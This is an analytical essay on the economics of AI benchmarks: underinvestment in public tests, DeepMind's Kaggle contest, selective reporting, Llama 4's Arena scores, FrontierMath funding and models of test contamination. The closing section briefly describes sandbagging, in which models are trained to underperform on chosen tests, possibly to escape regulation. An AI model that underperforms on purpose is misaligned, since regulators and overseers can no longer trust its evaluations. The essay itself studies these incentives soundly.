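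Dates can also be compared across benchmarks, since a month is the same length whatever the test. By September 2026, each problem in FrontierMath Tier 4 had been solved by at least one model, though no single model had solved them all. Reaching that point took 14 months, while models took more than five years to beat ARC-AGI-1 and less than eight months to beat ARC-AGI-3. A new scoring formula cannot change these dates, but the intervals depend on how hard the designers made each test, so they cannot be combined into a rate of progress.

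Human task length also has a natural unit, as long as the claim specifies the type of task, the success rate and the people whose times were used. An increase from one hour to 27 hours means that models now complete, with a 50% success rate, checkable tasks that take skilled people 27 times as long, which does not mean the models are 27 times as capable. To extend the measure, METR needs people to do ever longer tasks, and according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks could easily cost over a million dollars.

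## Does a commercial developer gain by building a general intelligence test?

A company that trains frontier models could easily spend a million dollars on human testers, which would be a lot of money for a nonprofit like METR. Yet nonprofits run ARC-AGI and the time-horizon measure. The standard economic explanation is that whoever pays for a public test gets only part of the benefit. Developers do have reasons to build their own tests, but mostly tests of skills they can sell.

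### A test as a public good

In economics, a public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and its maker cannot easily stop others from using it. A published benchmark mostly fits this description. Suppose Google spent $5 million on an excellent test of how well models learn new skills. Without paying Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could use the test to find faults in their own models, a bank could use the scores to choose a supplier, and a government could use them to decide which models need closer checks.

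Google could avoid this by keeping the test private. It would still learn where its own models are weak, without helping its rivals do the same. But buyers and governments would have little reason to trust a score on a test that no outsider had seen. A developer can therefore keep a test private and still get much of its value as a guide to training, but the public gets very little from it.

### Esposito and Zhang's model

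Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, turn this explanation into a formal model. They begin with an AI system's score:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here, s is the score and q is the system's true quality. ξ (xi) is a systematic bias, such as one caused by contamination, and ε is random noise. The paper calls B the benchmark's validity, but B mainly measures how well the test separates the best systems, which is narrower than construct validity. The noise is divided by B, so halving B doubles the typical random error.

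Each item on the test adds something to B:

B = Σ ω × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

In this formula, ω is the item's weight, θ its difficulty and c the capability of the best current models. The function φ is largest when θ equals c, so an item is most useful when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. We can't compare frontier models using a primary-school sum that they all get right or a problem that they all fail. The last term, z, measures how predictable an item has become, for instance through leaks or because developers have trained for that kind of question. It runs from 0 to 1, and an item has lost half its usefulness when z is 0.5.

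As models improve, c rises, the old items become too easy and B falls. To restore B, the test's maker has to write harder items. Esposito and Zhang assume that each step up in difficulty costs more than the last, because fewer people can write such items. A good item writer needs to know a field deeply, understand how AI models fail, and be able to write a question with a defensible answer. In their view, ten thousand less expert evaluators cannot replace a hundred such writers.

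The last part of the model compares how much a private producer would invest in the test with the amount that would be best for society, which maximises the test's value minus its cost. A private producer pays the whole cost but receives only a share α of the value, so it stops investing too early. Esposito and Zhang call this share appropriability.

To illustrate how large the gap can be, suppose that spending I million dollars on a test creates social value of 2√I million dollars, so that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Society's net gain, 2√I − I million dollars, is greatest when I = 1, where the test costs $1 million and is worth $2 million.

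A firm that captures 30% of the value maximises 0.6√I − I instead. This is greatest when I = 0.09, so the firm spends $90,000. If it spent the full $1 million, it would get back only $600,000. The firm spends 9% of the ideal amount, but society still gets 51% of the possible net gain ($510,000 instead of $1 million), because the first dollars spent add the most value.

The 9% figure depends on the assumption that value grows with the square root of I. If the value were four times the fourth root of I, the ideal spending would still be $1 million, but the firm would spend about $200,000. The firm underspends in both cases, but we can't use the model to work out how much a real firm would underspend. Esposito and Zhang list the true value of α as an open question.

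### The evidence from micro1

Esposito and Zhang support their assumption about rising costs with pay data from micro1, a company that supplies professionals to train and evaluate AI models. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned about 15–25% more per hour through micro1 than in their main jobs. This premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

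Micro1 sells expert labour, so it benefits if AI companies and governments believe that such labour is scarce and essential. Esposito and Zhang do not state whether they have ties to the company. Their source for the pay data is a companion paper, still in preparation, whose four listed authors include A. Ansari, probably Ali Ansari, Micro1's founder and chief executive. The figures may be right, but readers should treat them as evidence from an interested party until someone else can check them.

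The data also support the model only weakly, because they show that harder tasks pay more but not that the cost of a useful item rises faster and faster as models improve. The difference in pay is modest too, at 28 percentage points, or $28 an hour for someone who earns $100 an hour in their main job.

Also, not every useful item needs a rare expert. The model has a single scale of difficulty, but some tasks are easy for people and hard for machines. For months, ARC-AGI-3 distinguished between frontier AI models using games that members of the public could finish. Builders can also make some tests harder without writing each item from scratch. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, an AI model has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation, without seeing the code. The programs can range from simple utilities to software with millions of lines.

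Even this gives limited protection. Tom Adamczewski, who develops MirrorCode, expected it to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before its release. The assumption of rising costs is most convincing for tests of expert knowledge, such as research mathematics, and less so for tests of learning or planning.

### What a developer gets in return

A developer's most direct gain is a target for training. Nicholas Kang and Michael Aaron, who work on benchmarks at Kaggle, Google's data-science contest site, explained in their talk *Agentic Evaluations at Scale* (2026) that developers cannot measure their progress on an ability that has no benchmark. This is a good reason to build a test, but not to publish it, and it applies most strongly to abilities that customers will pay for.

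Kang gave the example of a wastewater engineer in Turkey with 20 years of experience who knew of fatal accidents caused by people ignoring safety rules. The engineer built a benchmark to test whether AI could help prevent such accidents. Kang said this kind of knowledge was outside the AI companies' immediate economic priorities.

A public test can also attract researchers outside the company. ARC Prize's 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams and 90 papers. Even one week of work per team would total 28 years. After the 2024 contest, ARC Prize reported that startups had changed their priorities to work on ARC-AGI and that large companies had begun their own projects. A developer that sponsors such a contest gets many ideas cheaply, although its rivals can read the same papers.

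Whoever designs a test decides which abilities count and under what conditions. Kang described a benchmark that Kaggle published with one AI company. A competitor objected to the results, reran the test with compaction switched on, and published much better scores for its own model. It probably did so because it thought people paid attention to such comparisons.

### Google DeepMind's contest

Google DeepMind's cognitive framework is the clearest case of a large developer trying to measure general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues give public-spirited reasons for it, arguing that without a clear framework, people make subjective claims about AGI, progress is hard to track, and responsible governance is more difficult.

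To get the missing tests built, Google offered the public $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle for benchmarks of the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes were two awards of $10,000 for each faculty and four grand prizes of $25,000. The competition ran from 17 March to 16 April 2026.

The results came out on 1 June. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on a software site, one grand prize went to Eros GenAI for GAUGE, which tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. Users of the forum Hacker News complained that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. The article repeats this charge without evidence, and a benchmark can be sound even if an AI model wrote its description. But the dispute illustrates a problem Kang had mentioned while the contest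 was running, which is that judging such entries takes human experts, and it is hard to get them to agree.

In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, one winner of an executive-functions award describes Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games whose rules or goals change partway through. In one game, the player chooses each turn whether to gather resources or build a farm that will produce them later. A Claude Haiku model spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time, and kept building even after writing that this had been a critical mistake.

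Five people tried the Turn Bench games and found them trivial. The gap between them and the models is interesting, but five testers fall far short of the representative sample of adults that Burnell and colleagues ask for. The winner also concedes that Turn Bench does not closely match real work and has not been shown to be stable when the prompts change.

The prize money therefore paid for ideas for tests rather than finished tests. ARC Prize paid its human testers at least $115 per session. At that rate, giving 1,000 adults one session for each of the five faculties would cost $575,000, not counting staff or premises. That is nearly three times the contest's total prize money.

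Google's models did not come first in every entry. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes an entry based on scheduling employees' shifts, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 84.2, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 71.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 63.1. On *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry on metacognition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.58 and GPT-5.4 0.53, while Google's best model, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.48. Using an older model put Google at a disadvantage. Two entries are too few to show a pattern, but an open contest gives its sponsor less control over which model wins.

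Google may also have had a competitive motive. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Google's top models often ranked outside the top five on benchmark leaderboards, which gives the company a reason to want different tests. However, there is no direct evidence that Google ran the contest for this reason, and its researchers had been working on how to measure AGI since at least 2023.

In November, Google DeepMind released a finished benchmark. *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* (Kelly, 2026) presented it as a test of reliability. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) describes its 544 elementary questions, in 136 groups of four similar items. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

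The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.6% on the main measure, which requires correct answers to all four variants across repeated attempts. Google keeps 432 of the questions secret, which is necessary for a good test of this kind.

Humanity's First Exam covers 20 basic capabilities, but 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects, so it is better evidence of how reliably models see than of how intelligent they are. It also measures something customers want, since a company can't leave an AI agent unsupervised if it makes simple mistakes. Google deserves credit for publishing a weakness that its own models probably share. Still, this test was much easier to produce than the human percentiles for ten faculties that Google's framework calls for.

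### GDPval and OpenAI's five levels

GDPval, the most ambitious test OpenAI has built, is closer to the company's economic definition of AGI. Released in September 2025, it has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work. A typical task includes some files and requires a finished product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a care plan. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

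GDPval resembles a small version of Nilsson's employment test. It is broad and has a human baseline, but it leaves out physical work. In its original form, it also gives the model a complete assignment, so the model doesn't have to find out what the client wants or learn the job over several months. A high score shows that a model can produce many kinds of professional work, but not that it could learn an unfamiliar occupation, as Chollet's definition would require.

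GDPval is useful to OpenAI because a law firm can see at once why a good score on legal briefs matters, whereas a score on an abstract game requires a long explanation. In the first results, however, a competitor's model scored higher than OpenAI's own GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, matching or beating the human expert in just under half of its comparisons.

OpenAI's five-level scale is not a test at all. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, describes the levels, which the company presented to its staff in July 2024:

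1. chatbots that can hold a conversation
2. "reasoners" that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools
3. agents that can take actions
4. AI that can help with invention
5. AI that can do the work of a whole organisation

Executives told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2. The published description has no tasks, scoring rule or pass mark, so outsiders could not check the claim. The term AGI does not appear on the scale.

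Goldman suggests that this vagueness may have been useful to OpenAI. Being close to Level 2 implied that the company was neither falling behind nor racing ahead in a way that might alarm people. This is a journalist's interpretation, and the scale would look much the same if it were only a planning aid for employees. But as a substitute for a test, a scale without tasks costs almost nothing and can't produce an embarrassing result. A bare announcement, like the one OpenAI's president made about Astra, costs even less.

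These cases suggest that developers gain from measuring a wide range of abilities, as long as customers recognise those abilities. The evidence that they gain from a true general intelligence test is much weaker. Google has come closest. It published a plan and paid outsiders for ideas, but the test it then released measures reliability rather than general intelligence.

### When rivalry produces too many tests

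In the core of their model, Esposito and Zhang assume that a firm's gain is always a share of society's gain. This leaves out what a firm can take from its competitors. In the invented example, a well-known test might also win its maker customers from rivals, worth 1.6√I to the firm. Society gains nothing from this, because the rivals lose what the firm wins. The firm would then maximise 2.2√I − I and spend $1.21 million, more than the ideal $1 million.

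So rivalry can lead to too much spending on tests as well as too little, and it also affects what the money buys. A firm that builds a test to win customers will prefer one on which it expects to do well. Esposito and Zhang deal with this in an extension to their model:

ω = ω₀ + λ × ℓ × a

Here ω₀ is the weight an item would have without interference, ℓ is the effort a firm makes to influence the test, λ is how open the design process is to influence, and a indicates whether the item favours the firm. The more that sales, regulation or reputation depend on the score, the more a firm gains from this effort.

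A firm can bias a test in its favour without openly changing the weights, by choosing which abilities to include or by retiring the test once the results become unfavourable. Esposito and Zhang conclude that there are too few independent tests at the frontier and too many that favour their makers.

The number of new benchmarks is consistent with part of this conclusion. Kang estimates that more than ten appear every day, and says that their leaderboards often go out of date once the researchers move on to another project. Tests are clearly plentiful, but good ones that somebody keeps up to date are scarce. But Kang's estimate doesn't show that most of the new tests are flattering, since many come from academics with no model to sell.

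A company would also gain little from a test on which its own model always came first, because buyers would soon ignore the results. This may be one reason OpenAI was willing to publish a test on which an Anthropic model won. What developers leave untested is a more serious problem, because readers can see an unfavourable score only if someone has built the test.

### Who pays for tests

Nonprofits, including ARC Prize, METR and Epoch AI, do much of the work on general tests. They don't sell models, but they are not always independent of companies that do. OpenAI, for example, paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Developers and the platforms they own also help in kind. Kaggle let contest entrants run their tests on frontier models, and raised the computing allowance for Turn Bench so that the team could finish its runs.

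Prize money is easier to trace, but much of it goes to people who solve tests rather than build them. ARC Prize described its first contest as a $1 million experiment, and ARC Prize (2026) announced a $37,500 milestone prize for open-source systems that play ARC-AGI-3. Prizes for writing benchmarks are usually smaller. The largest benchmark-writing contest described here is Google's, at $200,000. The contest that accompanies Humanity's First Exam offers $50,000 in Kaggle merchandise for questions that frontier models still get wrong. DEV Community's *Join the Kaggle Benchmarking Challenge* (2026) advertised a total of $2,500 for five winners.

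Data vendors also supply money and labour for benchmarks. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, built Humanity's Last Exam with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. A difficult exam benefits a vendor by advertising the experts it can recruit. The vendor has no model of its own to promote, but the companies whose models are tested may also be its customers.

Running a test can cost as much as building it, and the cost recurs with every new model, so a one-off prize or grant does not cover testing for long. Turn Bench has eight variants with 100 scenarios each, and a game can last 20 turns or more, so a full run may need about 16,000 responses from each model. Kaggle's poker benchmark needed about 400,000 hands to reach statistically significant results, according to Aaron. ARC Prize's twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $360,000 at retail prices.

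Epoch AI's benchmarking staff are nevertheless optimistic. The host of its podcast suggested that spending millions of dollars on tests that last a year or two might be unsustainable. Adamczewski replied that tests become more expensive as AI improves, but their benefits may rise too, because it becomes more important to know what AI can do. If every other test were saturated, a test that still worked would be extremely valuable to the one team that had it. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, suggested judging benchmark budgets as a percentage of AI companies' revenue.

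By that standard, tests are cheap. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $5 million test would cost 0.025% of revenue, which weakens the idea that developers avoid general tests because they can't afford them. Burnham also argues that even a test that models saturate on the day of its release shows how far AI has come. Epoch AI is paid to build benchmarks and so has an interest in this view, but the argument is reasonable.

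Even if a test became more valuable, the gap between private and social spending would remain. If the test in the invented example became twice as valuable, ideal spending would rise from $1 million to $4 million. The firm that captures 30% of the value would raise its own spending from $90,000 to $360,000, which is still only 9% of the ideal. Closing the gap would require the firm to capture a larger share of the value. Adamczewski's team with the last working test might do that by charging for access, but a developer would find it harder, because its competitors would have little reason to pay a rival to grade their models.

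## When do developers report, withhold or shape their scores?

A developer that has run a test can keep the score private. Economists have studied the same choice among sellers of many kinds of goods, and their simplest model predicts that almost all sellers will publish. AI developers have more freedom than that model assumes, because they also choose the test, the date and the harness.

### Why silence should be bad news

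In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their product at no cost will normally do so, because buyers will assume the worst about anyone who stays silent.

Suppose AI models are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and customers pay what they expect a model to be worth. If no developer publishes a score, customers value every model at the average, 0.5. Any developer with a better model than that gains by publishing. Customers then realise that the models without published scores are below 0.5 and value them at 0.25, which gives developers with models between 0.25 and 0.5 a reason to publish as well. This continues until every developer except the one with the worst model has a reason to publish.

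A cost of publishing stops the process partway, as the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. Call the cost k, and suppose that every developer with a quality below some threshold t stays silent. Customers value the silent models at their average, t/2. A developer exactly at the threshold does equally well either way:

t − k = t/2, so t = 2k

If k is 0.2, developers with a quality below 0.4 stay silent, and customers value their models at 0.2. A developer with a quality of 0.5 nets 0.3 by publishing, which is more than the 0.2 it would get by staying silent. One with a quality of 0.3 would net only 0.1 by publishing, so it stays silent. Customers still take silence as a sign of low quality, but 40% of developers now choose it, including some with middling models. If k reaches 0.5, no developer publishes.

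The cost of running a test is rarely a serious obstacle for a frontier developer. Even the most expensive run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost less than $50,000. Verrecchia considered a different drawback, that publishing gives useful information to competitors. If that drawback is also small, the theory predicts that developers will publish nearly all their results on important tests.

### What customers don't know

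This prediction assumes customers know that the developer has a score. In 1985, Ronald Dye, another accounting scholar, analyzed the case where they don't. Suppose publishing is free but half of all developers never ran the test. A silent developer may be hiding a bad result or may have no result, so customers can't assume the worst. Developers who ran the test publish only if their quality is above about 0.41. At that threshold, the silent group also has an average quality of about 0.41, because it combines untested models averaging 0.5 with hidden ones averaging 0.21. So about 41% of the developers with a score hide it, even though publishing is free.

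AI developers can also choose which of many tests to report. Suppose a developer compares its model with a rival's on 20 tests, and each model wins ten. If the developer publishes only its ten wins, every number is accurate, but its model appears to have won every test. The developer can also publish before the rival's next release, or pick a favourable harness. OpenAI nearly tripled one model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings.

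Developers also choose which comparisons to publish. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 in July 2026, Fortune (2026) noted that the company did not say how the model compared with the latest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. On an open-source coding benchmark, it trailed both companies' flagships. This fits the theory's prediction that undisclosed results are unfavorable, though it isn't clear whether Meta had run the comparison and withheld it. Mark Zuckerberg was promoting the model for its low cost, which is a legitimate reason to emphasize other numbers.

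### Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of a shaped score also involves Meta. Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena, is a website where users type a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns these votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

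In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 models and reported a rating of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick. The version that people could download was a different model. It ranked 32nd on the site, according to a comment that Tsai reproduces in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*.

LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised its entry to appeal to human voters, in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2025). A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and had optimised this one for chat. The news report containing this reply, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, also points out that the entry did not explicitly break the site's rules.

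Some people also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on test questions, but this remains conjecture. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* traces the accusation to online rumours and quotes Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, calling it "simply not true".

There is better evidence that Meta used special versions on more than one test. In an interview reported by The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said the results "were fudged a little bit" and the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving on bad terms, but Fortune (2026) also reported in April that Meta had later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its scores. Neither account says that Meta trained on the test questions.

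Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page puts the released Maverick at a respectable 15th of the 101 models on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, but readers had to notice the phrase and guess what it meant.

### Twenty-seven private entries

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) suggested that Meta had tried many more versions than the one it announced. The researchers examined records of two million Arena contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unreleased models, they also collected about 5,800 contests from early 2025, including anonymous models' answers about their identity.

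The study found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, plus another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard. It found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. A developer could withdraw any variant without making its rating public. Eight of the study's 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on the site, and the paper discloses this.

Testing many variants raises the best rating even if the variants are all equally good, because each rating is based on a limited number of votes and so has a random error. If these errors follow a normal distribution, any one entry has a 93.3% chance of being rated less than 1.5 standard deviations too high. The chance that this holds for all of ten entries is 0.933^10, or about 50%. So the best of ten equally good entries is rated at least 1.5 standard deviations too high about half the time, and 1.54 standard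 deviations too high on average.

The table shows how the excess grows, and what it means in Arena points if the standard deviation is 10 points.

| Equal variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard deviations | In Arena points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues simulated the same effect and reported much larger gains, but their two descriptions of the result are inconsistent. One gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, and the other gives about 50 points from testing 20. A second simulation showed that a developer with weaker models could overtake one with stronger models if only the weaker developer tested several variants.

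They also tried it on the real site in March 2025, first submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere considered good enough to release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

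The ratings of the identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 10, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters liked them.

### The advantage of seeing the questions

Private testing also gives developers data, because every contest shows them a prompt from a real user. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. On some days a single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%.

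This matters because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To measure the effect of training on such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They then compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with an AI model as judge. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9% as the share of Arena data increased. Scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU did not improve, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

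The site also retired models unevenly. It listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing in contests. If users' questions change over time, a retired model keeps a rating earned on the old mix of questions. In a simulation with four models and two types of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final order of all four.

### What LMArena disputed and changed

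LMArena rejects several of these claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says the study's simulation used an arbitrary variance. The real gain, according to LMArena, is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrinks towards zero as new users vote.

LMArena has the stronger argument about chance. Picking the best of ten equal variants would add 100 points only if the standard deviation of their scores were 65 points, several times what the live test suggests. The excess also shrinks as new votes come in, falling by half if a model chosen on 2,000 lucky votes then receives 2,000 new ones.

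Even with fresh votes, developers still benefit from choosing among variants that really differ. LMArena considers this good because it helps developers find their best model. That is reasonable if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality. But if voters favour a chatty or flattering style, a developer with 27 attempts will find the variant that best matches that preference. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first reply did not address this incentive, and pointed out that the unpublished ratings would have shown how well each company was really doing.

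Some of the other disputes are narrow. LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its statistics, not 8.8%. The smaller figure covers only models whose developers release everything, including the training data. If models with only their weights released are added, the study's own count is 38.6%, close to LMArena's. LMArena is also right that ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge, is a different test from the Arena. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings correlate very closely with the Arena's, but doubling a model's win rate on ArenaHard does not mean its Arena rating would double.

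The two sides also disagree about whether developers had equal access. LMArena says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. Singh and colleagues call the practice undisclosed and think only some companies knew about it.

LMArena (2025) updated its policy in May 2025 to state that all developers may test several variants before release. If a developer tests more than ten in parallel, the rating stays "provisional" until the released model has collected 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised to publish a list of retired models and the full voting record behind the leaderboard. It did not adopt the study's first recommendation, to publish the rating of every variant. A developer that tests exactly ten avoids the provisional label, although the highest rating among ten equally good variants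 is already about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

The dispute over FrontierMath was about access to the questions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on this benchmark, far more than any earlier model. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, recount that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, that it and Epoch AI had agreed to keep the funding secret until o3 came out, and that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

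Epoch AI largely confirmed this in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, one of its leaders, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. OpenAI could see a large share of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set.

In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 and found a score of about 10%. OpenAI said it had tuned the released model for speed and everyday use. Epoch AI noted that OpenAI might also have used more computing power and a different selection of problems. These explanations are plausible, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

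For four months, the public had only the company's own report of its score, and the company had paid for the benchmark and seen many of the answers. Branford and Kraft say that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation", but this goes too far, since Epoch AI could still run its own test and publish a lower score.

### When does training on the test pay?

A promise not to train on test questions is hard to enforce, because outsiders seldom see the training data. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, treat the temptation as a game between developers. Each developer i chooses a contamination level c, from 0 (no test data in training) to 1 (nothing but test data). Its payoff is:

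u = m(c − c̄) − αc − βp(c) − γ, where γ applies only if c is above zero

The first term is the benefit of outscoring competitors. It depends on the difference between the developer's contamination and its rivals' average, c̄, multiplied by m, which is how much the market rewards that difference. The second term, αc, is the damage to the model's general quality. The third is the expected penalty for getting caught, where p(c) is the probability of detection and β is the size of the penalty. The last, γ, is a fixed cost incurred for any amount of cheating.

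A developer cannot change c̄, so its best choice does not depend on what its rivals do. If m is no greater than α, honesty is always best. Otherwise the answer depends on how detection works. The simplest case is p(c) = c, so that a model with 30% contamination has a 30% chance of detection. Every extra unit of contamination then brings the same net gain, m − α − β, and a developer that cheats at all will go all the way. Full contamination pays if:

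m > α + β + γ

If the benefit of cheating is m = 10 and the costs are α = 3, β = 4 and γ = 2, the costs add up to 9, so every developer cheats to gain 1. But when they all cheat, nobody has a better score than anyone else, so the benefit disappears and each gets a payoff of −9. If they had all stayed honest, each would have got zero. Raising the penalty β to 6 brings the costs to 11, and nobody cheats.

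That deterrent fails if mild contamination is hard to detect. Suppose the probability of detection is c², so 30% contamination has only a 9% chance of being detected. Even with the higher penalty of 6, the developer's best choice is now 58% contamination, which yields a small net gain. Godey and colleagues believe that real detection works more like this, and that developers value benchmark scores more than the quality they lose. Nobody has measured these quantities, so the model can't be used to estimate how many developers cheat, though it explains why they might.

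The team's own behaviour is better evidence of the incentive. Godey and colleagues work mainly at Inria, a French public research institute, and had no product to sell. They still decided not to remove test questions from their training data, because their model would be compared with others whose developers had not thoroughly removed them either.

They also deliberately trained one set of models on test questions. Those models reached competitive scores and wrote only moderately worse text. But even when test data made up 75% of the mixture in the last stage of training, the models did not score far above other open models.

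Contamination can also increase unintentionally. Godey and colleagues searched for MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo, a family of fully open models. The first version's data contained exact matches for 1% of the questions, and the second's for 24%. Some matches aren't evidence of contamination, since a phrase such as "Which of the following statements is true?" could appear in unrelated text.

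The filters that developers use to select high-quality web pages may contribute to test contamination. Godey and colleagues hid 35 test items among 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranked them all with four filters. The filter used for OLMo 2's training data put every hidden item from MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages, a leaked question becomes about 20 times more common in the training data. A developer can therefore truthfully deny training on the test on purpose even if its model is contaminated.

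### How many tasks it takes to rig a leaderboard

Many leaderboards combine dozens of tasks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) compares such a leaderboard to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Cheating by training a model on one task's data is like bribing one voter to rank that candidate first.

Finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to train on is provably NP-hard when the leaderboard ranks models by mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats on each task, averaged across tasks. No known method can solve every large case of an NP-hard problem quickly. This is weak protection in practice, because a cheat doesn't need the best solution, and actual leaderboards may be easier to solve than the worst case.

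More usefully, they also calculated, for each model on two real leaderboards, the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on to reach first place.

| Leaderboard | Ranking by average score | Ranking by mean win rate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | 16 subjects (28%) | 44.5 subjects (78%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | 13 tasks (54%) | 22 tasks (92%) |

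The numbers are medians over all the models. An invented example shows why the ranking rule matters. On a leaderboard with ten tasks and 101 models, the leader scores 80% on every task and beats every rival, while a mediocre model scores 60% on every task and beats half of its rivals. If training on a task raises the mediocre model's score there to 100%, training on six tasks lifts its average to 84%, above the leader's 80%. Under mean win rate, which averages the share of rivals a model beats on each task, even training on nine tasks gives it only 95%, while the leader still has 99.1%. The difference arises because winning a task by a larger margin raises a model's average but not its win rate.

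The calculation assumes that training on a task puts the model in first place on that task and has no effect on others. Results from Inria's deliberately contaminated models suggest that the first assumption overstates the benefit of cheating. The second may understate it, since practice on one task often helps with similar ones. The number of tasks is also a poor measure of effort, because a developer that collects the whole of MMLU from the web gets all 57 subjects at once.

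### Bad scores that developers published anyway

Developers sometimes publish unflattering results. ARC Prize reported that in 2025 OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all included ARC-AGI in the model cards that accompany their releases. None of them controlled the benchmark, and their scores on its second version were low for most of that year. OpenAI also published GDPval results in which an Anthropic model came first. When Meta released the first Muse Spark in April 2026, it published figures in which the model trailed its rivals on some tests.

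These cases count against the idea that companies publish only good results, but they fit disclosure theory quite well. ARC Prize tests leading models itself and publishes the scores, so a developer that left out ARC-AGI would hide very little and might look evasive. A low score also wasn't embarrassing while every competitor scored low. Developers have much more freedom to choose what they report from tests that only they can run.

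One could measure selective reporting by listing the tests each company drops from its successive model cards and checking whether the company was trailing its competitors on them at the time. Nobody appears to have published such a count for 2026. The count would need careful interpretation, because developers have a good reason to drop a test that all the leading models have saturated.

### Reasons to look weaker

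A developer might sometimes prefer a low score, which is easy to produce. It can limit the model's reasoning, choose a poor harness or make little effort to get the model's best performance. Eriksson and colleagues also cite research showing that developers can train models to underperform on chosen tests, a practice researchers call sandbagging.

Regulation can give developers a reason to lower their scores. The EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and developers of those models have extra duties. A developer could avoid some of these duties if its model appeared less capable. This incentive is limited because the Act also presumes systemic risk above a certain amount of training compute, regardless of test scores. There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has lowered a score to escape the rules.

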